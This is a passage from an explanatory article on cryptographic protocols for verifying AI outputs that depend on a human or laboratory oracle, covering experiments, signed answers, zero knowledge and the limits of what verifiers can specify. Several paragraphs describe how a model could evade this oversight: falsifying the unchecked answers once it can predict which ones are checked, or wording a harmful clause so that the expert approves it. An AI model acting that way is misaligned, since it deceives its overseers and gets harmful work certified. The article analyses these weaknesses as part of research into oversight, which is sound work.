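| 2²⁶ (67.1 million) | 80 | 15.5 ms | 0.12× | 58.8× |

At every size, the median number of queries was between 74 and 80, because the robustness hardly changed. The verifier took less time than direct evaluation only at the two largest sizes, where the prover still took about 60 times as long. This comparison understates the protocol's advantage, since each of the oracle's answers took only a fraction of a nanosecond to look up in a table. If a person needed a second for each answer, 67 million answers would take more than two years without a break, and 80 would take less than a minute and a half.

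However, the prover needs all 67 million answers, which it could look up in the experiment. A model that works with a human judge would have to predict most of them, and the verifier rejects if even one checked answer is wrong. If the model predicts each answer correctly 99% of the time, it passes 76 checks only 47% of the time. So the protocol can easily reject a correct output from an honest model that can't predict the judge's answers perfectly.

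The choice of test cases also favoured the protocol. The researchers kept only images for which the computation with 256 views accepted the right digit and was at least 1/8-robust. At each size, the median robustness was between 0.30 and 0.32, which they could calculate exactly because they had all the oracle's answers. A verifier without them cannot know whether a vote is 80 to 20 or 51 to 49, so it needs some other reason to trust its value of ε.

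Guan and colleagues point out that the verifier does not need a prover for this task, because it could estimate the majority by sampling about as many views as it checks in the protocol. The prover becomes useful when the computation processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions, and the test circuits do neither. So the experiment shows that the protocol runs and how the resources it needs grow, but not that it helps with a realistic oversight task.

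A second experiment measured how much time the prover saves without a hash tree. No other protocol for computations with oracles had been implemented, so Guan and colleagues used Flock, the hash-based system that proves evaluations of the BLAKE3 function. Keeping its interactive oracle proof but replacing the hash tree with rewinding made the prover 1.8 to 2.1 times faster. For about a million basic steps of the function, proving time fell from 19.8 to 10.6 seconds.

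Part of the gain comes from not computing the hashes, and part from encoding some sections of the proof only when the verifier asks for them. The rewinding version can also use a smaller field, because a soundness error of about 2⁻⁴⁰ is enough with a live verifier. But the proof convinces only the verifier who controls the machine, whereas anyone can check a Flock proof later. The measurements also don't count the work of saving and restoring the prover, although restoring a real model requires copying its state before every query.

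### Signed answers

A person or database can also sign each answer. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, consider an oracle that digitally signs every question together with its answer. Only the holder of a secret key can produce these signatures, but anyone can check them. The prover can then give a short argument that it has correctly signed answers from which the output follows. In the contract example, the prover cannot change the lawyer's one "harmful" to "acceptable" without forging a signature. This works even if the computation is not robust, and the verifier does not have to ask the lawyer anything.

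But the lawyer still has to read all 1,000 clauses, because the prover needs a signature for each answer. Signatures save no expert time on a contract that only one verifier will check. They are more useful when a database or laboratory can sign its results automatically, or when many people want to verify the same result. Every verifier has to trust the signer to sign only genuine answers and to keep the key secret.

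Signatures also make privacy possible. Suppose a company claims to have a molecule that passes certain laboratory tests, but wants to keep the molecule's structure secret. Chiesa and colleagues proved that, without signatures, no protocol can verify all claims of this kind in zero knowledge, even if the verifier does as much work as the original computation. The verifier can't ask the laboratory about the molecule without knowing its structure, and if it doesn't ask, a cheating prover can pretend that some arbitrary molecule passed. With signatures, the prover can show in zero knowledge that it has results signed by the laboratory for a molecule that passed.

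*Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (Goldwasser and Kalai, November 2026) constructs short proofs that the prover can update after every step. These would suit an AI system that keeps working as its users give it new information. If the oracle's answers are signed, anyone can check the proof without querying the oracle. In the version for unsigned answers, the computation must be robust and use little memory, and the verifier must hold a secret key. Both versions assume that learning with errors is hard.

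The secret key hides which answers the verifier will check. A prover that could predict which 80 of 1,000 answers the verifier will check could report those truthfully and falsify enough of the others to reverse a majority. Goldwasser and Kalai proved that a deterministic verifier without a secret key cannot prevent this attack if the public setup is much shorter than the input and the verifier makes far fewer queries than the computation does.

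Updating the proof also requires a stronger form of robustness. The proof has to show that the state of the computation is correct after every step, so each state has to be robust. A majority vote can fail this condition even if its result is clear, because a single false answer changes the running count.

### What the verifier has to specify

Each of these protocols treats the oracle's answers as correct by definition. If the model words a harmful clause so cleverly that the lawyer approves it, the protocol counts "acceptable" as the correct answer, and the prover can follow the protocol honestly and still prove that the contract passes.

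The verifier also has to specify the computation, including which questions to ask and how to combine the answers. Two clauses may each be acceptable alone but harmful together. A computation that checks one clause at a time will approve a contract containing them, and the proof that it was carried out correctly will be valid. Asking about every pair of 1,000 clauses would take 499,500 questions. A verifier could check some computations of that size with far fewer queries, but somebody first has to realise that pairs matter. When people train a model to do something they do not know how to do themselves, they may be unable to specify the computation at all. Chen and colleagues leave this case open.
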